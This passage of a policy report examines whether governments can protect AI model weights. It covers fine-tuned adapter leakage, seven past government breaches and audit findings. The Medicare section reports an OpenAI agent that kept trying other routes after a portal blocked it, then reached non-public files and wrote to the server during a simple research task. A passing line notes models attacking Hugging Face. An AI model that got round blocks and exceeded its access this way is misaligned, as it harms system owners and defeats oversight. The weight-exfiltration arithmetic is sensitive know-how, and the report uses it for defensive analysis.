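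In June, a joint task force of the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, was still assessing how to deploy commercial models safely on the government's most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*.

### Open-weight models, before and after fine-tuning

An agency that can't obtain closed weights, or doesn't want to depend on their owner, can install an open-weight model. In June, the software company Palantir announced a product for US agencies built on Nvidia's Nemotron open models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can run it on air-gapped machines, train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights. Palantir says its software enforces isolation, controls which data a model may use and keeps records for auditors.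 Mitchell names no agency that has installed the product. The intended buyers include agencies working on agriculture, education and transport, so weights trained on government data may be held by agencies with little experience of guarding secrets.

A publicly downloadable model does not need to be kept secret, but a version fine-tuned on confidential documents does, because it may have memorised parts of them. A thief could type the opening of a document likely to be in the training data and see whether the model completes it. The public original makes the search easier because the thief can give both versions the same prompt. Any information that only the fine-tuned version produces probably came from the agency's files.

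The secret part can also be much smaller than the model. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the trainer leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and learns two thin tables, B and A. The model then uses

W′ = W + BA

in place of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. Thin tables with a width of 16 hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 percent as many. At that ratio, the adaptation of a 2-terabyte model would take up about 8 gigabytes, and the thief can download the rest legally.

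RAND's output limits would give such a file little protection, because RAND set them in proportion to the full weights. Under the suggested SL4 cap of 100 gigabytes a year, 8 gigabytes could be transferred out in about a month. SL5 limits each disc to a hundredth of the weights, and the file would fit within that limit, though reviewers would still have to approve the disc. An agency that fine-tunes an open model this way should set its limits by the size of the adaptation and guard the adaptation at least as closely as the documents used to train it.

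In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. But the White House told developers the same day that its voluntary testing programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An agency that installs an open-weight model will therefore have to test it or rely on someone else's tests.

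### Outside the United States

There is less public evidence from other countries, and most of it concerns access to models. In November 2026, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity model and helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). This kind of access doesn't require NATO to hold the weights.

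Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models with their safeguards off. This is evidence that the institute had privileged access, but not that the closed weights were on a British government machine, because OpenAI could have disabled the safeguards for the institute on its own servers.

The table sets out the main cases. Where the location of the weights is an inference, it says so.

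| Deployment | Owner of the machines | Holder of the weights | Network type | Public evidence of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | US Energy Department | The lab, as well as OpenAI | Classified, shared by three labs | Armed delivery; cleared OpenAI advisers; nothing on storage |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI or its suppliers | OpenAI | Unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate |
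| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in GovCloud | Amazon | Amazon (inferred), as well as OpenAI | Unclassified government cloud | Amazon's general description of Bedrock |
| Claude Gov | Not public | Partner platforms (inferred), as well as Anthropic | National security systems | Court record: risk scores that Anthropic can't see; no blocking |
| Mythos at the NSA | Not public | Anthropic; any NSA copy is not public | Not public | None |
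| CoreWeave and Leidos cloud (planned) | Not public | Depends on the models installed | Classified, inside SCIFs | Planned accreditation |
| Palantir and Nvidia product | The agency | The agency; the original is public | Air-gapped | The companies' own claims |
| OpenAI model at NATO | Not public | OpenAI; any NATO copy is not public | Not public | None |

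## What do past breaches of government systems show?

Governments publish very little about how they guard model weights. The best evidence of how well their systems resist skilled intruders therefore comes from thefts of other data, such as personnel files or email. The seven breaches below all hit unclassified systems, the kind that civilian government hosting would use. Five were in the United States, one in Britain and one in Australia.

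### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it also managed background checks for security clearances. The news site Krebs on Security (2016) based its timeline of the OPM breach on a report by the Republican majority staff of the House oversight committee.

In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) that data was leaving its network. OPM chose to watch the intruder to learn more. On 7 May a second intruder logged in as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks, and installed a back door. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May, after it saw keystroke-recording software appear on database administrators' computers. OPM was confident that it had solved the problem, but the second intruder still had access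 to its network.

That intruder copied the background-check files in July and August 2014, 4.2 million personnel records in December, and fingerprints beginning in March 2015. OPM found the first trace on 15 April 2015, 343 days after the KeyPoint login. By then the hackers, whom most accounts link to the Chinese government, had files on more than 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Many of the files recorded debts, drug use or mental health treatment. The theft even exposed people who weren't in the files, because the CIA did its own background checks and a supposed State Department employee with no OPM record might well be a spy. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing.

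The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from their inspector general. According to Quimbee's summary of a later lawsuit, *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, the inspector general at one point advised OPM to shut its systems down until it could secure them better. Federal rules had long required two-step login for remote access, but OPM introduced it only in early 2015. The committee's staff judged that having it earlier would have cut off the intruder. Courthouse News reported that an appeals court later let employees sue over OPM's decision to carry on despite "repeated and forceful warnings", though the court decided only that the allegations were plausible.

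It is less clear how the hackers got the contractor's login. The advocacy group EPIC, summarising the plaintiffs' case, says the hackers stole it during earlier intrusions into OPM's systems, along with manuals on how those systems worked. OPM could see so little of its network traffic that the committee's staff could not establish exactly how and when the hackers first got in.

### Break-ins through suppliers

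SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). It hid malicious code in updates to Orion, and customers installed the updates because they came from the real supplier. The intelligence service gained access to the networks of nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

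Nobody raised the alarm about the SolarWinds breach until December 2020, nearly two years after Russian hackers first broke into the company. Agencies were exposed for less time, because their exposure began only when the altered version of SolarWinds' Orion software reached them. Those that installed the update promptly were following standard security advice, but doing so gave the hackers a way in. Investigators had trouble reconstructing what happened because some agencies had preserved much less data than others. GAO had listed federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997, but that warning was very general.

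In 2023, Chinese hackers read American officials' email through a flaw in Microsoft's cloud. After a user logs in, a cloud service issues a token, a small signed file that lets the user back in without entering the password again. Anyone with the signing key can make tokens for other people's accounts. The hackers, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. A second flaw made the system accept the same key for business and government accounts, so the hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service.

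The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. It found that the hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

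The State Department caught the hackers. Its security staff had written an alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Microsoft had not noticed that the hackers had its key, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when they had obtained it.

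The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. There was also reason to expect an attack on keys, because security companies link Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys behind SecurID, a login-code system with tens of millions of users. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that its published explanation of the theft of its own key was wrong, but did not correct it until March 2024.

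The US Treasury breach of 2024 also began with a supplier's key. BeyondTrust, whose software let support staff control Treasury employees' computers remotely, told the department on 8 December that somebody had obtained a key protecting the service. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee at the end of that month, the Treasury said the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. It blamed a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. As with SolarWinds, the product was a tool for administering other machines, so it already had access to them.

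### Software on the agencies' own servers

Keeping software in-house avoids some of these problems, but then the agency has to keep it patched. SharePoint is a Microsoft program for sharing documents, and many organisations run it on their own servers. ProPublica reported that Chinese state hackers were exploiting flaws in the self-hosted version by 7 July 2025. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but the hackers found a way round it, so even servers that were patched immediately remained vulnerable until Microsoft issued another.

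Flaws in SharePoint let intruders read everything stored in it and run code on the network. The hundreds of victims included the Department of Homeland Security and the NNSA, the agency that oversees Los Alamos. Homeland Security said there was no evidence that anyone had taken data. The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, said it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. Both departments said this within weeks of the attack, and a lack of evidence is reassuring only if the victim's logs are good enough to show a theft.

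The SharePoint attacks that began in July put Chinese hackers on the office systems of the agency responsible for the weights of o3, a frontier model, at Los Alamos. If Keating's date for the supercomputer's move is right, the weights were not yet on a classified network when the attacks began. Nothing public suggests that the intruders got into the lab, let alone the supercomputer, and a document-sharing server should be well separated from both.

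Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In early 2021, hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, including versions that federal agencies ran on their own premises. GAO explained that the hackers could install web shells, small programs that kept working after the victim patched the original flaw. GAO's summary describes a potential effect on email servers across the government but does not give the number of agencies that lost data.

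Microsoft planned to end support for the on-premises versions of SharePoint in July 2026 and urged customers to move to its online service. An agency that moves no longer has to patch its own server, but it relies more on Microsoft to protect its signing keys.

Britain's Legal Aid Agency, which pays for lawyers for people in England and Wales who can't afford them, discovered an attack on its online services on 23 April 2025. More than three weeks later, it learned that the damage was much worse than it had thought. The Ministry of Justice said the attackers had downloaded a significant amount of data on people who had applied for legal aid since 2010, which might include criminal records, national ID numbers and debts. The ministry did not say how the attackers got in. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called the agency's IT system antiquated.

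### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that pays out benefits, ran the portal. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. He said the portal blocked the model repeatedly, and the model tried other routes until it reached files that were not meant for the public.

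*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) adds that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent was running without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The agent read some of the portal's internal program files and settings and also wrote to the server. OpenAI said the agent wrote only a small test file, and found no evidence that it had opened patient records, obtained passwords, deleted anything or left itself a way back in. Albanese said the portal held only non-sensitive statistics and that the rest of the Services Australia network appeared unaffected, though the investigation was still under way. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*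 that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

Most of the political anger was about how long it took for the government to find out.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
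| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI first told the government about its agent's break-in to a Medicare portal 83 days after it happened, and the break-in was announced after 97 days. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident at least 29 days before the company told the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Albanese objected both to the delay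 and to the fact that OpenAI had just written to a public mailbox.

The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia took 12 days to ask for details, going by the dates Bot Mutiny gives from the Guardian's reporting. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that a 2024 audit had already found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". Services Australia had agreed to ten recommendations from the national audit office, ANAO. The government had also warned its agencies about AI. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, online by late May, said that frontier models increased the risks from known flaws and old systems and created a "vulnerability storm".

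Services Australia did not detect the break-in on its own. OpenAI found it while searching billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that review, the agency might still not know about the break-in, and a hostile intruder would not have sent an email. OpenAI could do the search because it had kept the agent's records. If the agent had been running on a government's own isolated servers, only that government could have searched those records.

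OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* cover whether AI companies should have to report such incidents, how agencies should pass warnings to one another, and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate.

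### What carries over to model weights

The six breaches with a known entry method fall into four of RAND's nine categories of attack: stealing credentials, attacking the supply chain, attacking the access-control system itself, and running unauthorised code. These categories overlap. The Treasury intruder, for example, attacked access controls through a supplier.

| Breach | Way in | Time undetected | What the intruders took | What failed first | Earlier warnings |
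|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | Stolen credentials | 343 days | Files on 21.5 million people | OPM's own systems, on the plaintiffs' account | Repeated, from the inspector general |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Supply chain | Nearly two years at the supplier, less at agencies | Access to nine agencies' networks; full losses unclear | The supplier | General only |
| Microsoft's cloud, 2023 | Access controls (forged tokens) | At least six weeks | About 60,000 State Department emails, and others | The supplier | Key overdue for retirement; group known to steal keys |
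| Treasury, 2024 | Access controls (a supplier's key) | Unclear | Unclassified documents | The supplier | Unclear |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Unauthorised code | Unclear | Nothing sensitive, according to the agencies | Servers at the agencies, through flaws in Microsoft's product | A patch that didn't hold |
| Legal Aid Agency, 2025 | Not public | Unclear | Applicants' data back to 2010 | The agency | Ageing IT |
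| Medicare portal, 2026 | Unauthorised code | 83 days, until OpenAI's email | Internal program files; no personal data found | The agency | A 2024 audit; the advisory on AI |

None of the published accounts involves a bribed employee or a physical break-in, perhaps because the intruders could get what they wanted remotely.

All four methods would work against a site that holds model weights. Encrypting the weights helps only while the key is safe, and a typical key is 32 bytes, far too small to trigger a limit on outgoing data. A thief would still have to copy the encrypted weights, but with forged credentials the copying might look like an administrator's backup.

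Suppliers are probably the hardest problem for a government to fix alone. When a developer gives a government a copy of its weights, the security of that copy depends on the companies that supply the site's login service, monitoring software and remote support. The security of the developer's own copy still depends on the developer's suppliers. An air gap would have stopped the SharePoint and Medicare intrusions, which came over the internet. It might not have kept out the tampered Orion updates, because staff carry updates into isolated networks too, but it would have made it hard for the malicious code to send anything back.

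Late detection gives a thief time to copy slowly. In the 343 days that the OPM intruder had, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model at about 540 kilobits per second, a rate that would not stand out on most office networks. In the six weeks that Storm-0558 had, the thief would need about 4.4 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one person streaming a film. RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 100 gigabytes a year would hold the theft to about 94 gigabytes even over 343 days, less than 5 percent of the file, provided the intruder couldn't switch the limit off.

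Personal records and email are harder to protect than model weights in one important way, because many people need to read them. OPM had to give investigators at outside contractors access to its files, and officials need to be able to read their email from anywhere. Most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, as RAND noted, so a site can let thousands of people use a model while letting hardly anyone read the weight files.

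This also makes theft easier to spot. Big Yellow Taxi gave false alarms because people open email all day, in many ways. On a well-designed site, almost nothing except the model's own servers should read the weights, so an alert on any other access should rarely be false. And a thief who steals a twentieth of a personnel database still has the secrets of about a million people, whereas a twentieth of a weight file is much less likely to be useful.

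However, a site has these advantages only if an agency builds it to provide them. An agency that stores the weights on an ordinary file server, next to its other data and under the same administrator accounts, protects them no better than OPM protected its records. The advantage is also smaller for a model fine-tuned on agency files, because the valuable part may be only a few gigabytes.

The breaches provide less evidence about tampering than about theft, because investigators mostly looked for stolen data. Krebs on Security relayed a question from someone in the intelligence community about whether hackers who spent so long in OPM's systems could have granted security clearances to their own people. Krebs had heard no good answer. The OPM, SharePoint and Medicare intruders could all write files or run code as well as read data, the access needed to alter a model or its safety filters. Comparing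 digital fingerprints would reveal changed weights, but an agency often edits its filters and instructions, so an unauthorised edit to those is easier to miss.

### How far to trust the record

These seven breaches cannot be used to calculate a breach rate, because they include only breaches that someone detected and disclosed. Detection often depended on luck or outside help. The Treasury learned of its breach from its supplier, and Services Australia learned of its own from the company whose agent had broken in. Breaches of personal data tend to become public because the law usually requires the breached organization to tell the people affected. A stolen weight file contains no list of people to notify, so a government that lost one might have no similar duty to disclose the theft and several reasons not to.

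Past breaches also don't show what share of attacked government systems were breached, because nobody publishes how many were attacked without success. The Australian National Audit Office reported that government bodies accounted for 31 percent of the cyber incidents reported to the Australian Signals Directorate in 2022–23. That could be because their defences are poor, attackers prefer to target them, or they are better at reporting incidents.

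Governments can suffer more breaches than companies even if their defences are better, because attackers may target them more often. Suppose an agency faces 100 serious attacks a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, while a company faces ten, each with a 10 percent chance. The agency can expect two breaches a year and the company one, although each attack on the agency is one-fifth as likely to succeed. Governments also attract the strongest attackers, and Russian or Chinese state hackers carried out, or probably carried out, five of the seven breaches here. The record is therefore weak evidence that governments defend themselves worse than companies do.

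The record of past breaches is better evidence of what would happen to weights on a typical agency network. The intelligence services that targeted OPM and the State Department are also among those most likely to steal a frontier model, so a government can't assume that its weights would face weaker attackers than its email did. If anything, the record probably understates the risk. Six of the seven breaches happened before AI models could break into a hardened network unaided for a few hundred dollars. In the seventh, an AI agent got into a government server while its task was only to look up medical spending figures.

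## What do government auditors find when they test security?

Auditors examine government systems whether or not anyone has noticed a breach, so their reports give a wider view of security weaknesses than known breaches do. US auditors have reported the same kinds of weakness for years, including incomplete logs, slow repairs and poor records of what is on the network. But much of their work is checking plans and paperwork, and the main audits of 2026 did not measure any system against RAND's security levels.

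### How the audits work

After an attack on an agency, GAO's auditors work out what the intruders took, how the agency responded and which weaknesses let them in. They also review agencies that have had no known attack. In the most technical reviews, specialists go through the settings of particular systems with the agency's staff. Nick Marinos, who leads this work, said in a podcast from GAO (2026) that the auditors tell an agency about a weakness as soon as they find it. An agency may therefore have fixed dozens of problems by the time the public report appears.

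GAO's government-wide reviews rely more on documents. Auditors collect plans, contracts and inventories, compare them with federal guidance and interview officials. In a June 2026 audit of cloud services, GAO rated each practice as fully, partially or not implemented. The lowest rating covered both agencies that had done nothing and agencies that couldn't supply enough evidence. This method also depends on agencies cooperating. When GAO audited the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team with wide access to agency systems, four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

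Inspectors general give yearly ratings under FISMA on a five-level scale: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimised. A programme normally has to reach Level 4, "managed and measurable", to count as effective. Inspectors general often hire an accounting firm to do the work. For fiscal year 2025, Ernst & Young examined a selection of systems from five divisions of the Department of Health and Human Services, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026). The firm judged the department as of 31 July 2025, and the inspector general published the result eight months later, in March 2026.

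### What an "open" recommendation means

GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed what the agency did about it, so every recommendation is open on the day GAO publishes it. GAO's running list, *Information Security*, shows all 40 zero trust recommendations from November 2026 as open, but it is too early to judge from this how fast the agencies are working. An agency may also have fixed a problem without having proved it to GAO.

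Open recommendations vary a lot in importance. NASA's chief information officer had 30 of them in January 2026, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026). Three came from a 2015 report about saving money on mobile phones. Sixteen came from one review of how NASA manages cyber risk, and some of these are serious. On four systems, assessors had found that critical security controls fell short, but the records did not always include a recommended fix or the remaining risk. GAO also told NASA to make sure each system's impact rating matched its actual risk. If a system that holds model weights is rated too low, the weights could be underprotected.

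GAO has published three totals for its cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and they don't fit together well.

| Date of count | Made since 2010 | Not fully implemented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,610 | 567 | 35% |
| December 2025 | 4,441 | 593 | 13% |
| April 2026 | About 4,000 | About 700 | About 18% |

The first count, in GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2024), includes only recommendations from public reports. The second, in GAO's *Government Performance* (2025), has no such limit and probably includes recommendations from confidential reports. It also combines recommendations that agencies implemented with those that GAO closed for other reasons. The third, in a GAO blog post (2026), is rounded. Agencies evidently act on most of GAO's recommendations eventually, but the totals can't show whether the backlog is growing or shrinking.

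The totals also cover much more than government computers. GAO put federal information security on its high-risk list in 1997, then expanded the category to include critical infrastructure in 2003 and personal data in 2015. Of the 1,610 recommendations in the 2024 count, 839 dealt with securing federal systems and information. Agencies had not implemented 221 of those, or 26 percent. The rate for all the recommendations was higher, at 35 percent, but a thief may need only one unfixed weakness to get in.

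### The yearly ratings

Most large civilian agencies have failed their yearly security assessments. Inspectors general rated 18 of 23 agencies "not effective" for 2021 and 15 for 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'*. GAO found that no more than eight of the 23 were rated effective in any fiscal year from 2017 to 2022. Its count ends there, so it doesn't show whether agencies have improved since.

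Results vary widely in fiscal 2025 reports on individual agencies. The Small Business Administration had written security policies but had not applied them consistently, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*. FedScoop reported that the agency fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the top rating in the tenth, incident response.

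The Environmental Protection Agency did much better. Its inspector general's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated it Level 4 overall and on 19 of 25 measures, but found deficiencies in data loss prevention, controls on supplier risk and training for particular roles. Data loss prevention, the tools and rules that stop sensitive files from leaving a network, is the main thing a site with model weights would need to get right. Attackers also got in through suppliers in several of the worst federal breaches. An agency can thus earn a good overall rating and still be weak in the areas that matter most for protecting weights.

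The overall level averages metrics that credit agencies for many things that would do little to stop a state from stealing a large file. FEDweek noted that agencies and inspectors general have complained that some of the metrics aren't useful. Someone choosing a site for a model would learn more from the rating for each area than from the overall level.

Weak logging would directly help a thief. If someone slowly copied weights from a system without good logs, investigators might never learn how much was taken. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had not fully met federal requirements for recording events on their systems. More than two years later, NASA still had an open recommendation on logging. So did the State Department, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), even though a mailbox log had allowed State's own staff to catch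 the hackers in Microsoft's cloud in 2023.

### Three audits from 2026

GAO published three audits in 2026 on defences that a site hosting AI models would need. The June audit covers cloud services, *Quantum Computing* covers encryption, and the November audit covers zero trust.

| Audit | Agencies | What GAO examined | Main result | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud data, June | 4 | Contracts, plans and interviews about eight systems | Three systems fully followed three key practices | 12, to three agencies |
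| Post-quantum encryption, October | 24 | Inventories, funding assessments and other plans | No agency fully addressed the three practices | 89, to 23 agencies, in a 2025 confidential version |
| Zero trust, November | 22 | Implementation plans | Five agencies followed all the selected guidance | 40, to 17 agencies |

#### Zero trust

Almost every agency in the November audit had a plan to adopt zero trust. Twenty had fully developed plans, according to FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026). NASA had a partial plan. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan but was tracking progress in its many component agencies. Five agencies followed all the guidance: the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

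The article's headline overstates the result. GAO measured how far agencies had addressed federal guidance "in their zero trust implementation plans", not whether they had zero trust in place. An agency could do well with a thorough plan and few working controls, or lose marks despite strong controls because it hadn't documented who was responsible for them. Among other things, GAO told the Commerce Department to document those responsibilities.

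Some of the gaps in the plans have practical consequences. GAO told the Agriculture Department to finish identifying the "actors" in its systems, meaning the people, accounts and programs that use them. A network can't properly check every actor without a full list of them.

RAND's scale requires the "Advanced" stage of CISA's zero trust model at SL3 and the "Optimal" stage at SL4. GAO checked whether agencies had recorded the stage that each of their most important systems had reached. Thirteen agencies had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. GAO's published results cover only whether the stages were recorded, so an agency that had recorded every system at "Traditional", the lowest stage, would have passed.

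The audit therefore can't show whether any agency meets SL3 or SL4, but it does show that nine of 22 agencies lacked a complete record for the systems they considered most valuable or most sensitive. Those agencies might not be able to tell a developer whether a proposed host for its weights was at the Advanced stage. The Department of Health and Human Services might be better able to answer than some agencies with a central plan, because it tracks its progress on the same CISA model that RAND uses.

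GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the 24 Defense Department business IT programmes it reviewed had no plan to adopt zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline.

#### Cloud services

GAO's cloud audit covered eight systems, two each at the State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs departments and the Small Business Administration. It checked whether the agencies monitored their cloud services continuously, had procedures for incidents, and had contracts that set measurable standards for the provider. Five of the eight systems had adequate contracts, but only three had adequate monitoring.

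Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review the security reports that the cloud provider sent them. This matters for any model in a vendor-run government cloud, where the agency depends on the provider to report problems. An agency that doesn't read the reports could miss a warning about strange traffic near the weight files.

Eight systems are too few to say much about the whole government, and GAO warned that the sample was not generalisable. Even if GAO had drawn the eight at random from all federal cloud systems, the true share that followed all three practices could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 76 percent. An earlier GAO audit, from May 2023, adds some support, with similarly mixed results at the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. GAO made 35 recommendations and reported a year later that the agencies had not implemented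 most of them.

#### Encryption

The encryption audit deals with the threat from quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. A large enough one could break some of the encryption that agencies use now. No such machine exists yet. According to GAO, most industry experts expect one, possibly as soon as the 2030s, though their estimates vary widely. A thief could copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a machine is available.

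GAO asked whether agencies had listed their systems with encryption vulnerable to quantum computers, estimated the cost of replacing it and tested the replacements. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reported that only one agency had fully completed any of these steps. The delay poses little danger to the weights of an ordinary commercial model, because a model from 2026 will probably be worth very little by the time anyone can decrypt it. The danger is greater for prompts, or for a model fine-tuned on secret files, because a government may need to keep those secrets for decades.

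The inventories are a more immediate concern because most agencies left out some of their high-impact systems or most valuable assets. Agencies blamed a shortage of experts and a lack of automated tools. One unnamed department said its unclassified network supported more than four million devices. An agency that doesn't know which encryption protects its main systems will have trouble showing a developer that it can protect the keys to a weight file.

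Some of these findings may be out of date. The audit covers the period from February 2024 to September 2025, when GAO finished the confidential version, and preparing a public version took another year. In June 2026 the White House budget office ordered agencies to write plans for replacing vulnerable encryption by the end of October, FedScoop reported.

### Good plans and slow repairs

Results can differ widely within one agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs was among the five agencies that followed all the zero trust guidance, but it was also among the three that received recommendations on cloud security. Its inspector general had told it to keep better track of planned repairs and to add other protections when it couldn't fix a flaw on time. According to GAO, it had done neither as of July 2025.

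Audits can rule out a security level more easily than they can prove one. RAND's requirements are minimums, so a single missing measure shows that a system falls short. To show that a system reaches SL3, an auditor would have to check every requirement and then test whether the controls worked together. Federal auditors have no reason to do this, because no federal rule mentions RAND's levels. They don't routinely check, for instance, whether a server limits its output to a small fraction of the weights or whether fewer than 20 people can copy a particular file.

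### Britain and Australia

*Government cyber resilience*, published by Britain's National Audit Office in January 2025, has better evidence about working systems. It draws on independent assessments of 58 critical IT systems in government departments, which found significant gaps, including basic controls at a low level of maturity. Departments were also using at least 228 "legacy" systems, old technology that is hard to maintain or protect, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. The Legal Aid Agency, whose IT the Law Society called antiquated, discovered its breach three months after the report was published.

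The staffing figures may be the most important for protecting model weights. In 2023–24, one in three cybersecurity posts in the British government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and 70 percent of its specialist security architects were on temporary contracts. A government could recruit the team of about 100 that RAND's SL4 calls for, but it would compete with its own departments for people they already can't hire.

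Australia offers a rare chance to compare an audit with a later incident. The Australian National Audit Office faulted Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents, and two years later the agency showed the same weakness when it responded slowly to OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

A few apparent successes, such as the inspector general's warnings to OPM before its breach, don't show that auditors can predict breaches. When inspectors general rate 15 of 23 agencies as ineffective, hackers who picked an agency at random would have a 65 percent chance of picking one with a poor rating. A proper test would compare the breach rates of agencies with good and bad ratings, and account for attackers preferring some agencies to others.

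### From an average agency to a chosen site

A careful government would put frontier weights at a site with experienced staff, such as a weapons laboratory, rather than on an average agency system. It could also build a separate network for the model. Most of the audits above provide very little evidence about such a site because they cover unclassified systems across whole departments, where one neglected office can lower the overall result. Most findings on classified systems are secret.

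However, a site is rarely as separate as it looks on a plan, because it may use the department's login service, monitoring software, help desk and suppliers. Large civilian agencies, for example, get network monitoring tools through a shared CISA programme, which GAO concluded in June 2025 needed further guidance and action. The SharePoint attacks of 2025 reached even the NNSA, which oversees the weapons labs. An intruder who can create an administrator account in the department's login system can get into even a well-guarded server that accepts logins from that system.

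Agencies told GAO that limited staff and money were among the reasons for the gaps in their zero trust plans. The same shortages would also affect a government AI site, though a site with its own budget can avoid some of them, at least while the project has political support.

The audits' relevance to a site depends on how much the site shares with its department. A poor departmental rating should count heavily against a site that uses the department's accounts and administrators, but it is only weak evidence against one with its own staff, hardware, login system and logs. The audits are a good reason not to put valuable model weights on an ordinary civilian network, but they don't show that a government can't build a safe site.

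Published audit findings are also a poor basis for comparing governments with companies. The public knows that the Environmental Protection Agency has trouble with data loss prevention because the law requires an independent assessment every year and the inspector general published the result. Few AI companies face a similar requirement. Their customers mostly see certificates and summaries that the companies choose to release, so a lack of published failings is not evidence that a company has better security.

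Congress can use public audits to ask officials why they haven't acted, and a developer can read them before handing over its weights. But GAO can't force an agency to follow its recommendations, and it publishes only part of what it finds. Of the 95 recommendations open at the State Department in January 2026, GAO classed 71 as sensitive. This secrecy is reasonable, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, but a developer relying on public reports could miss most of the problems at a site.

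A developer would learn more from a direct test than from any of these ratings. Testers could place a dummy file the size of a real model on the proposed system, try to copy it out over several months, and record how far they got before anyone noticed.

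## How does government buying affect security?

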